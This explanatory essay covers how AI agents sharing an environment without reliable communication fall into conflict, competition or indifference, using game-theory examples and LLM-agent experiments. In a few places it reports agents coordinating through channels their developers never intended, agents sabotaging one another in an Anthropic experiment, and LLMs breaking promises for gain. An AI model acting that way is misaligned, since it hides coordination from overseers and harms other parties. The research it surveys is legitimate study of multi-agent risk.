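# How AI Agents Treat One Another Without Reliable Communication: Conflict, Competition or Indifference

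## The question, the three relations and the basic games

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions to pursue a goal. When several agents act in the same environment, what each achieves can depend on what the others do, even if nobody planned for them to meet, and often they can't communicate reliably. Researchers study how agents treat one another in this situation using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices. They also use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error alongside other learners, and, more recently, experiments with LLM agents, which use a large language model to choose their actions.

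Suppose two firms rent space on one server. The first firm's agent must rebuild a search index by morning, and the second firm's agent must work through a backlog of invoices. Both have administrator rights and need memory and disk space, but neither has a way to contact the other. During the night, each finds unfamiliar processes running and the disk filling up. Each could kill those processes, take as much disk space as it can before it runs out, carry on as if alone, or leave some space for the other. Which will they do, and should any of these count as the default, meaning the relation that arises when nobody has designed a mechanism to coordinate the agents?

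The case is plausible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reports from talks with industry that organisations rarely connect their agents on purpose. Agents working for different people may still meet through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a staged version in which three agents, initially unaware of each other, worked on one backend with incompatible instructions. It was inspired by behaviour the company had seen in deployment.

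### Four ways for communication to fail

The simplest failure is that no channel exists, meaning that one agent has no way to send another a message. It is hard to be sure of this, because agents can turn things into channels that nobody built as channels. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) puts four LLM agents on one key-value store, a simple database of labelled entries. Two of the four need each other's intermediate results to answer correctly, and they could exchange them only through the store. No prompt mentions other agents, messages or coordination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents that attacked another company had coordinated through channels their developers never intended.

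A channel can also exist but lose or garble messages. The sender then does not know whether the receiver got the correct message, and proofs from distributed computing show that no number of confirmations removes this doubt entirely.

A message can also arrive intact but mean something different to the receiver. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, where two firms' agents both use a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" but attach different operational meanings to it. They describe the result as a silent failure, since each agent acts on its own reading and nothing looks wrong to either. On the shared server, a file named "keep until the run finishes" would cause this problem if each agent took "the run" to mean its own.

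Finally, the receiver may understand a message but have no reason to believe it. If the invoice agent could leave a note claiming that its job is urgent and asking for more memory, an agent with a trivial job could leave the same note just as easily. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that anyone can send freely and that bind nobody. (Reid and colleagues use the term for misleading messages, such as an agent overstating its need for a shared resource, but the usual sense includes honest messages too.) How serious this problem is depends on what the agents want. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, because nobody gains by lying or deviating. The two firms' agents have no such assurance,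 and a faster or less noisy connection would not provide it.

All four failures are different from being unable to see what the other agent does. The index agent may be unable to send messages but still able to read the process list, file timestamps and logs. Two other agents might exchange messages freely while neither can check the other's claims. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) model teams mathematically, treating what members can observe and the cost of communication as separate dimensions. If every member can see the full state of the world, finding the best joint plan is about equally tractable with or without messages. If members can work out the state only by pooling their observations, planning is far harder without messages. Pynadath and Tambe also note that an action may itself carry information, as when an agent moves its files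 out of the way, but they still classify a team that has only such signals as having no communication.

These results hold for selfless teams that share one goal and have common knowledge of the same model of the situation, meaning that everyone knows the model, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Agents from two firms start with much less in common.

### Conflict, competition and indifference

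Two tests separate the relations. The first, dependence, is whether the agent would have acted differently if the other had been absent or had wanted something else. The second, aim, is whether the point of the action is to hinder the other agent.

In indifference, an agent's actions do not depend on what other agents do. The index agent starts at two o'clock and uses forty gigabytes of memory because its instructions call for that, and it would do the same on an empty machine. In competition, an agent responds to what others do but does not aim to hinder them. The index agent sees free disk space shrinking and claims its share early, which leaves less for the invoices, but it is not trying to stop them. In conflict, an agent responds to another agent by trying to reduce its ability to act or gain, and gives up something of its own to do so. For example, an agent might lock the other's account,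 which uses up resources, including time it could have spent on its own job.

Agents that make room for each other also show dependence without aim, so to count as competing, agents must also both want something scarce. Aim without dependence rarely occurs, because an agent cannot target something that makes no difference to its choice.

Aim is much harder to establish from the outside than dependence. An agent that kills an unknown process because it looks like debris leaves the same log entry as one that kills it to stop a rival. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would still act if the action had no effect on the rival. If killing the process freed the memory without harming the invoice job, the tidying agent would still do it, but the attacker would have no reason to.

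Indifferent agents can still harm one another. If the index agent empties the temporary directory every hour, as a well-kept program might, and the invoice agent keeps half-finished work there, the invoices are lost even though neither agent attacked the other. Reid and colleagues list this kind of link as a risk factor called substrate coupling, in which agents affect one another through a shared environment whether or not any of them models the others. Their example is a fixed pool of credits for an outside service, refilled once a day. No single agent has a reason to conserve, so the credits run out long before the refill, and the agents that used few of them stall along with the rest. Hammond and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

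### Five games on one server

The relation to expect between the agents depends on what each stands to gain, which game theorists show in a table. In the tables below, the index agent, A, picks a row and the invoice agent, B, picks a column. They choose once, at the same time, without exchanging messages. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose first that each agent has its own disk and processor and can run its job now or later. Each agent's payoff then depends only on its own choice.

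| | B runs now | B runs later |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs now** | 3, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **A runs later** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

A gets 3 by running now whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both run now. Indifference is the natural outcome here, and neither agent loses anything by it. Even a perfect communication channel would not help them.

The two jobs are in a pure coordination game if they must write to a common log in one of two formats and the log is readable only when both pick the same one.

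| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The agents can fail to coordinate even though their interests don't conflict. If nothing makes one of the two formats stand out, each agent can only guess, and random guesses match half the time. A single message would solve the problem if the receiver believed it. So would a convention, a regular way of acting that each agent follows because it expects the others to, as long as both agents have the same one.

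Hammond and colleagues tested that last condition in a small experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers yield to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which have them yield to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the result doesn't indicate how often real agents will disagree, but it shows that two agents with the same goal and sensible individual habits can block the road together.

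In the third game, the agents must trust each other to reach the better outcome. Their shared disk is badly fragmented, and a full reorganisation works only if both agents pause and move their files in the same hour. Each can instead tidy its own folder for a smaller but certain gain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

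| | B reorganises | B tidies own folder |
|---|---|---|
| **A reorganises** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A tidies own folder** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. To find one, go through the cells. If both reorganise, each has 4 and would fall to 3 by switching, so that is an equilibrium. If both tidy, each has 3 and would fall to 0 by switching alone, so that is an equilibrium as well. In the other two cells one agent is reorganising by itself for nothing and would gain by stopping. (By the same check, the log game has an equilibrium at each matching format.)

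Because the game has two equilibria, the concept of equilibrium alone does not determine what A should do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B reorganises. Reorganising then earns A an average of 4*p*, and tidying earns 3 for certain, so reorganising is better only when *p* is above three quarters. An agent that knows nothing about its neighbour and puts *p* at one half expects 2 from reorganising and 3 from tidying. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance for this comparison. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against a partner equally likely to do either thing. Here it is the equilibrium in which both agents tidy, although both would be better off if they both reorganised.

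This result depends entirely on the sizes of the payoffs. If the value of tidying falls from 3 to 1, A needs only a one-in-four chance that B will join in, which makes the joint reorganisation risk-dominant. Risk dominance is a criterion for choosing between equilibria, not a law of behaviour. Hammond and colleagues note that it is contentious whether the right equilibrium can always be identified.

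In the fourth game, hawk-dove, both agents want the same graphics processor. Each can either share it or seize it and terminate whatever else is running on it.

| | B seizes | B shares |
|---|---|---|
| **A seizes** | −1, −1 | 4, 0 |
| **A shares** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Mutual sharing is unstable because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by seizing. Mutual seizure is also unstable because either could give way and get 0 instead of −1. In the equilibria shown in the table, one agent seizes and the other gives way, but two identical strangers cannot settle which of them does which. In another equilibrium, each agent seizes with some probability, so some fights are expected. If the agents could see a difference between them, such as which process started first, they could use it to assign the roles and stop fighting without exchanging messages.

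The last table shows a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents call an outside service with an hourly quota, and each can hold back or flood the service with requests.

| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by flooding whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B floods. B faces the same payoffs, so both flood and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. The AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* describes the general pattern, in which rational agents following their own interests produce an outcome that none of them wants. Being able to communicate would not solve this, because a promise to hold back would not be binding, and B would gain by flooding whether or not it believed A's promise. Repeated meetings can change the outcome, because an agent then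 has future gains to lose.

There is an argument for restraint even in a single meeting. If A and B run on the same model, A might reason that B will very likely make the same choice. That leaves only the two outcomes in which they act alike, and mutual restraint is the better one. Hammond and colleagues trace this argument to Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality, and to evidential decision theory. It requires an opponent sufficiently similar to oneself, and two firms renting the same commercial model might meet that condition without knowing it.

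The payoffs in this last table are the same whether the flooding is competition or indifference. An agent is competing if it floods because a rival would otherwise use up the quota, and indifferent if it would send just as many requests if no other agent used the service.

The agents were silent in every table, but their conduct ranged from harmless independence to a fight over hardware. Calling one relation the default is therefore a claim about which payoffs agents usually face, and it needs evidence about actual deployments. The tables also assume that each agent knows which game it is in, and the pair on the server don't know this. An agent that sees only an unfamiliar process and shrinking disk space might be in any of the five games, and could treat a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma.

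### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together. Two agents share an objective if they win or lose as a team, but not if each wants the only prize for itself. They use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive situation, where interests partly overlap and partly diverge, if some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when pricing programs keep prices high at the expense of customers.

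Hammond and colleagues' categories describe outcomes, whereas conflict, competition and indifference describe how an agent acts, so the two sets only partly match. The failure in the log-format game is miscoordination. It can come from indifference, when each agent uses its habitual format, or from two agents trying to accommodate each other and guessing wrong. The stag hunt is a borderline case because the two agents' payoffs are not identical in every cell, but Hammond and colleagues allow miscoordination where interests largely coincide.

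The word "conflict" causes the most confusion. By their definition, the drained quota in the prisoner's dilemma counts as conflict, although neither agent targeted the other; by the two tests above, it is competition or indifference. When A seizes the graphics processor and B gives way, A gets 4 and B gets 0, and no other outcome would raise B's payoff without lowering A's. Their definition therefore does not count this as conflict, even though A killed B's processes to have the processor to itself. They acknowledge using the word more broadly than is common, which is reasonable for a survey of failures, since a depleted resource is a loss whatever the motives. To predict what an agent will do next, however, it matters whether its neighbour is a target or merely in the way.

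Collusion fits none of the three relations. Colluding agents' actions depend on one another but are not aimed at one another, and the harm falls on someone outside the game. Collusion would count as success in the payoff tables. If two sellers face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and neither undercuts the other, each gets 3, and the tables don't include their customers' losses.

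## What agents lose when messages are missing or unreliable

On the shared server, each agent holds back from the disk reorganisation only because it doubts the other. Over a connection that sometimes drops messages, some doubt always remains, even after the index agent writes "two o'clock" and the invoice agent answers "agreed". How much this matters depends on whether the agents need certainty or only good odds.

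### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists usually present the difficulty as a story about two generals camped north and south of an enemy army. If both attack at dawn, they win. If one attacks alone, the enemy destroys that general's army. They can communicate only through messengers who ride past the enemy, and any messenger may disappear on the way. The northern general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The southern general sends back a confirmation but won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived. The northern general can confirm the confirmation, but then doesn't know whether that message arrived.

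No exchange of messages can solve this problem. Suppose that some procedure sometimes leads to an attack and guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone. Among the exchanges that end in an attack, there must be one in which the fewest messages arrive. The sender of the last message to arrive in that exchange hears nothing afterwards, so she can't tell whether it got through, and she attacks either way. Because neither general ever attacks alone, the other general must also attack even if that message is lost. But then an attack happens with one fewer message arriving, which contradicts the assumption that this exchange had the fewest. The argument fails only if the fewest is zero, meaning that the generals attack without having heard from each other. This case is ruled out because the generals are assumed to start with no plan to attack.

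Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the result in 1990 in terms of common knowledge, an explanation Halpern sets out in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*. If a procedure guarantees coordination, then whenever the generals attack, it must be common knowledge between them that they are attacking. But over a channel that may lose any message, the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge. Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge. First the southern general knows the plan, then the northern general knows that the southern general knows it, and so on. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, and a finite exchange produces only finitely many.

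The obstacle is that messages may be lost, not that they are slow. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) shows that two messages are enough to guarantee a successful attack in some versions of the story where messages take a known time to arrive.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that being almost sure may not be enough either, even for agents that only want the best average payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives numbers for his example, which can also be applied to the server example.

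Two agents share a disk that is sound on 51% of nights and failing on the other 49%. Each agent can stay where it is or move its files to a new disk. Each earns 2 if both stay on a sound disk or both move off a failing one. An agent that moves alone loses 4, whether the disk is sound or failing. In every other case, an agent earns 0.

Only the index agent can read the disk's condition. If the disk is failing, the index agent's machine automatically notifies the invoice agent's machine, which automatically confirms, and the two machines keep confirming each other's messages until one goes missing. If each message has a 1% chance of going missing, the machines send about a hundred messages on average on a night when the disk is failing, and all but the last arrive. Each agent sees how many messages its own machine has sent, and then chooses what to do.

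If the disk is sound, the index agent stays, because moving can't earn it anything. The other cases follow one from another.

| What the agent has seen | What may have happened | Average from staying | Most it can average by moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent: no notice | Disk is sound (99.05%), or the notice went missing (0.95%) | 1.98 | −3.94 |
| Index agent: sent a notice, got no confirmation | Notice went missing, so the invoice agent stays (50.25%), or the confirmation did (49.75%) | 0 | −1.02 |
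| Invoice agent: confirmed once, heard nothing more | Confirmation went missing, so the index agent stays (50.25%), or the answer to it did (49.75%) | 0 | −1.02 |

The 50.25% is the probability that the notice went missing, given that either the notice or the confirmation did. The notice goes missing with probability 0.01. The confirmation can go missing only if the notice arrived, so its probability is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Dividing 0.01 by the total of 0.0199 gives 50.25%. Moving then averages at most −4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975, or about −1.02, while staying averages 0.

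The same calculation applies at every later stage. An agent whose machine has sent fifty messages thinks the fiftieth is slightly more likely to have gone missing than the answer to it. If the fiftieth went missing, the other agent is at a stage where it stays. So both agents stay every night. On most failing nights both know that the disk is failing, and each knows that the other knows, dozens of layers deep. If the failure were common knowledge, moving together would be an equilibrium. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this a sharp discontinuity, since no finite number of layers has nearly the same effect as common knowledge.

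The result depends on the payoffs as much as on the missing messages. With 4 to lose and 2 to gain, an agent should move only if the probability that the other will move is above two thirds, and it can never calculate that probability to be more than one half. If an agent that moved alone lost 1 instead of 4, the threshold would be one third, and moving as soon as there is a notice would become an equilibrium. The result therefore applies only to games in which the safe action is risk-dominant. It is fairly robust within those games, and *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players. It assumes that each agent follows the chain of reasoning through every stage and expects the other to do the same, which is demanding for a person or a language model.

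### Settling for good odds

The confirmations are part of the problem. Suppose the machines send one notice and never confirm it. The invoice agent moves if the notice arrives. The index agent can be 99% sure that the notice arrived, so its average payoff from moving is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4, or 1.94. The plan does not work on one failing night in a hundred, but on the others the agents save their files, which is far better than they do with a hundred confirmations. Both agents staying is still an equilibrium, so the plan works only if each expects the other to act on the notice.

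A mediator can have a similar effect. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a third party informs both players in the same way instead of leaving one to inform the other. The players can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs.

Engineers of working systems also give up on certainty. They accept a small chance of failure and reduce it by repeating messages and setting time limits. If each copy of a notice has an independent 1% chance of going missing, the chance of losing all three copies is one in a million. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a related classical proof that no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus (several machines settling on one value) if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. Practical protocols therefore assume some limit on delays.

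LLM agents don't automatically do as well as such protocols allow. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tests groups in which some members may send any message. Classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm can reach agreement when the group has at least 3*B* + 1 members, *B* of them faulty. Prompted LLM agents sometimes failed to agree even well within that limit. Passing their reports through a classical filter restored agreement when every agent could hear every other. In most of the failures in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), the agents never settled on a value, rather than agreeing on a bad one.

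### When a promise is worth believing

Even when every message arrives intact, the receiver has to decide whether to believe it. With cheap talk, that decision depends on what the sender could gain from a false message.

In the log-format game, the index agent gains nothing by lying. If the invoice agent believes the message "format 1", the index agent wants to use format 1, and it would have had no reason to send that message if it planned to use format 2. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) credits Joseph Farrell with showing in 1987 that talk can help players select one of several equilibria. Talk may also help two agents that would fight only because each fears the other. But it can fail even in the log-format game. If the invoice agent ignores every message, the index agent may as well send nonsense, and if the messages are nonsense, the invoice agent is right to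 ignore them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) notes that theory always allows such a "babbling" equilibrium.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled communication between parties whose interests only partly agree. Suppose the index agent controls the memory and wants to give the invoice job exactly what it needs. The need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 gigabytes, and only the invoice agent knows it. The invoice agent wants 10 gigabytes more than the job needs. The index agent can't trust an exact figure, because if it did, an invoice agent whose job needed 40 gigabytes would report 50.

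A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the invoice agent reports only "under 30" or "over 30", and the index agent responds with the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. An invoice agent that needs exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers to report "under 30" when it needs less than 30 and "over 30" when it needs more, so both messages are honest. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, which penalises the square of the gap between what an agent wants and what it gets, no finer division is credible with this much disagreement. If the invoice agent wants 25 gigabytes more than it needs, no division is credible and its messages carry no information.

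The stag hunt is harder to judge. In the disk example, tidying is worth 3 whatever the neighbour does, so an agent that means to tidy gains nothing by luring the other into reorganising. But tidying might go faster while the neighbour has paused its own work to reorganise, and then be worth 3.5. In that case, even an agent that plans to tidy wants the other to reorganise, so it would write "I will reorganise" whatever it planned. Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that a promise the sender would make in any case gives the receiver no information. The usual reply is that a sender who expects to be believed also wants to keep the promise, since reorganising together is worth 4. Which argument is right may depend on whether the sender decides what to do before or after sending the message.

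In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma like the quota game, flooding gives an agent a higher payoff whatever anyone promises, so talk should change nothing. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) has LLM agents make public announcements before one-shot games and reports that frontier models easily break their promises out of self-interest. Talk has more chance to matter when the dilemma is repeated, and it does matter for LLM agents that share a simulated fishery.

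### One word in a stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that LLM agents can use cheap talk. Over several rounds, four agents each chose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters got 0 and the hare hunters got 3. Because a stag hunter needs all three others to join, an agent that treats their choices as independent should hunt stag only if it thinks each is more than 67% likely to do so. In one version of the game, each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing.

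In groups of four different models (2024 versions of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), the word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In groups of two pairs, with each pair from one model family, it raised cooperation from 52.2% to 100%. The paired groups' average payoff over three rounds rose from 17.9 to 30, the highest possible. "Stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

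This was a pilot, and Madmoun and Lahlou don't state how many games it included. The game is also unusually well suited to communication. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so an agent has nothing to gain by lying and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. The silent agents behind the 0% result were playing safe rather than fighting or competing, because hunting hare harms nobody who does the same.

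Madmoun and Lahlou also tested communication in a public goods game, in which four agents could contribute tokens to a shared pot and then pay to punish one another. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed. Communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou's explanation is that agents who signalled goodwill became targets for exploitation and punishment.

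When the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4 instead, talk brought full contributions, up from 0% for OpenAI models including GPT-4o and o1-preview. But the four players split the pot equally, so each got back the full value of any token they contributed. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether talk can overcome a real conflict between private and common gain.

### Ten rounds of talk in four games

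Lorè and colleagues ran a much larger test. They paired each of four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) with a copy of itself in four repeated games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (another name for hawk-dove) and harmony, in which the cooperative action is best whatever the partner does. Each game appeared in six framings, such as business, team or international relations. For each combination of model, game and framing, 100 pairs played ten rounds without messages and another 100 exchanged one-sentence messages before each round, for a total of 19,200 pairs. The agents didn't know how many rounds they would play.

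Lorè and colleagues mainly measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Talk cut this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised joint cooperation from 42.2% to 72.3% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and from 55.9% to 82.5% in the stag hunt. In this stag hunt, an agent that plays safe earns 3 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner also plays safe, so it has a reason to falsely promise to cooperate. Joint cooperation rose despite this incentive, which is the one Aumann's objection requires.

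The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Without messages, Qwen and Granite changed their action more than nine times in ten. They did so even in the harmony game, where changing makes no sense, and there both agents alternated in every round in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs without messages. Lorè and colleagues suggest that such models may tend not to repeat the action they last printed. Falcon and Gemma changed much less often, and in the stag hunt they cooperated about nine times in ten with or without messages. Almost all of the stag-hunt gain from messages therefore came from Qwen and Granite. Messages may have helped more by interrupting their alternation than by reducing uncertainty about what the other agent would do.

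The prisoner's dilemma is more informative because talk raised cooperation in the steadier models too, from 70.5% to 79.8% for Falcon and from 71.8% to 82.3% for Gemma. The pairs met repeatedly and did not know when they would stop, so this doesn't contradict the theory of the one-shot game. Across the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, talk made actions significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five. All five had social or team framings.

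### False and altered messages

El Mir and colleagues returned to the four-player stag hunt, starting with the same four models, and replaced one agent with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds. Four honest agents all hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With the program present, this fell to 0%, as the rules guarantee, because the hunt fails if even one agent hunts hare.

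The other three hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and still 38% in the fifth, although their written reasoning showed that they had noticed the betrayal. They averaged 1.5 points a round, half of what they could have earned by hunting hare throughout. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on stag for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. The models that gave up earned 2.42 points a round, compared with 0.45 for those that persisted.

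The lying program also earned only 3 points a round, when honest cooperation would have earned it 10. It therefore models a saboteur or a broken agent rather than a competitor that lies for gain.

In a separate test without a liar, El Mir and colleagues hid some of the messages. When each agent could see only its two neighbours' messages and knew this, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the same messages were hidden without the agents being told, all four hunted stag in every round. The researchers conclude that cooperation fell because the agents knew messages were hidden, not because they lacked information. However, the prompt that disclosed the restriction also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?", and that question alone could make an agent more cautious.

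*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) altered agents' reports rather than adding a liar. Groups of identical agents, drawn from seven models, took turns announcing stag or hare. For some agents, the simulator reversed the choice after the model made it and wrote a matching justification. Later agents read the reversed choice, which also counted towards the result. In the setting Liu and colleagues examine most closely, five agents played and the hunt succeeded if at least three hunted stag. As the share of altered agents rose from 20% to 80%, the success rate fell from 97% to 12%.

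Most of that fall comes from the reversals themselves. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter is left. Judged by the agents' original choices, success fell only from 97% to 78%. So false reports discouraged the agents much less than the headline figure suggests, though their instructions told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

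Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of error, reversed choices and randomly replaced ones, using three models and a subset of the settings. In the first round, groups succeeded 61% of the time when choices were reversed and 82% when they were randomly replaced. By the third round the difference had disappeared.

### Whether a corrupted channel is worse than none

In principle, an unreliable channel doesn't have to hurt the agent receiving the messages. An agent that knew how often reports were false could ignore them. If the reports were always the opposite of the truth, it could reverse them and learn as much as it would from true ones. An agent is harmed when it trusts the reports too much or can't tell what the other agents believe.

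In El Mir and colleagues' games, agents in groups with a persistent liar believed too much and earned 1.5 points a round, less than the 3 that hunting hare guarantees. The same four models showed 0% cooperation in Madmoun and Lahlou's silent games, so without a channel they would presumably have hunted hare and earned the 3. On this evidence, a channel with a persistent liar was worse than silence. But groups with honest talk earned 8 points a round in El Mir and colleagues' games. Given these scores, opening a channel raises the average unless more than about three groups in four contain a liar. That threshold is specific to this game and these prompts, and it would be lower if a failed hunt lost more points.

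Liu and colleagues' figures look similar. When 80% of agents were altered, the unaltered ones earned 1.44 points a round, but they would have earned 2 by hunting hare. These figures can't settle the question, because the simulator reversed actions as well as messages and no group played without messages.

Lorè and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They replayed decisions from the games with talk, changed only the latest message and calculated how likely the agent was to switch its action. When the message was irrelevant text ("The sky is blue. Grass is green") labeled as coming from the partner, all four models became 0.5 to 10.9 percentage points more likely to switch than with no message. When the same text was labeled as unrelated, three of the four became less likely to switch. So the harm came from treating nonsense as the partner's words. The test measures switching rather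 than payoff, and the agents had already exchanged real messages in earlier rounds, so it doesn't show how a pair would fare if its channel had carried nonsense from the start.

A bad message also does less damage when the receiver can compare it with another source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an experiment that deliberately introduced faults into messages between agents, over 29,000 runs. Groups with a flat layout completed 53% of their tasks, because the correct information could reach an agent by another path. Groups that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy completed about 3%. In 21% of the failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem.

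## Agents that ignore one another

Missing or false messages matter only to agents that would have used them. Many agents would not have used them, because nothing in their design or instructions refers to other agents. They act as if they were alone, and whether this does harm depends on what they share.

### Other agents as part of the environment

The simplest way to use reinforcement learning with several agents is to let each one learn from its own rewards as if it were alone. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes such agents as independent learners, each of which treats the others as part of the environment and learns only from its own observations.

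In reality, what happens next depends on what all the agents do. Write *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) for the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when agent A does *a* and agent B does *b*. An independent learner has no *b* in its picture of the world. It experiences an average over whatever B happens to do:

*P*_A(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π_B(*b* | *s*) × *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

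Here π_B(*b* | *s*) is the probability that B chooses *b* in state *s*. A's rewards are averages of the same kind. While π_B stays fixed, so do these averages, and A can learn them like any other fact about its surroundings. If B is learning too, π_B changes, and so does A's average reward for the same action in the same state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) uses the common name for this difficulty, the moving target problem.

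In the hawk-dove game over the graphics processor, for example, A averages 3 from seizing and 1.6 from sharing while B seizes the processor one time in five, so A learns to seize. Suppose B then learns to seize nine times in ten. A now averages −0.5 from seizing and 0.2 from sharing. A has to unlearn its habit, and B may have changed again by the time A does. To A, the processor seems to have become less rewarding for no reason.

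In theory, independent learners are guaranteed to settle on a fixed way of acting only in a few special settings. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that they can still perform satisfactorily in practice.

An independent learner is unaware of other agents but not necessarily indifferent to them. If A stops seizing the processor because it keeps losing fights with B, its behaviour depends on B, and it is competing with B even though nothing in A represents B. To be strictly indifferent, an agent must follow a rule that other agents did not influence, such as one that a programmer wrote for a machine with a single user.

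LLM agents can be unaware of others for a different reason. An LLM agent's information about its situation comes from its instructions, its tools' output and its underlying model's training. If it is told to rebuild a search index and nothing mentions a second agent, it may not consider that there is one. Unlike the simple learner, though, it can infer another agent's presence from an unfamiliar process or a changed file. Agents in Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions did this and soon began to sabotage one another.

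An LLM agent may know about another agent and still not treat it as an agent. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when each can use the other as a tool, sending a prompt and getting back a result, but have trouble when the other is a long-lived peer with its own goals.

### When ignoring another agent is harmless

Two agents can safely ignore each other if neither one's actions change the other's payoffs or options. In the notation above, A's reward must depend only on A's own state and action, and the world must split into two parts that change separately:

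*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) = *P*_A(*s′*_A | *s*_A, *a*) × *P*_B(*s′*_B | *s*_B, *b*)

B's action then has no effect on anything A experiences. The target stops moving, so A faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The first of the five games, in which each agent has its own disk and processor, meets this condition.

The condition covers options as well as payoffs because an agent can harm another without changing what any outcome is worth. If the index agent locks a file that the invoice agent needs, the invoice agent can no longer process any invoices, even though each processed invoice would be worth as much as before.

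It is not enough for A's best choice to be the same whatever B does, because that choice can still harm B. In the quota game, flooding the service always gives A the most points, so A loses nothing by ignoring B. But A's flooding lowers B's score by 3 points if B holds back and by 4 if B floods too.

Searching for security flaws in software nearly meets the condition, because an agent that misses a flaw in one piece of code doesn't spoil another agent's search. Anthropic compared two ways of running such a search with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, people assigned each independent agent a part of the code to search. In the second, 45 agents with a shared forum chose where to look in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings.

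The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, while the group found 266 using 27 million. But about half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core directories, the independent agents found about 3 flaws per million tokens and the group about 5, which Anthropic regards as comparable. So these agents lost fairly little by working in isolation. However, a person had divided up the code beforehand, so they didn't need to coordinate to avoid all searching the same place.

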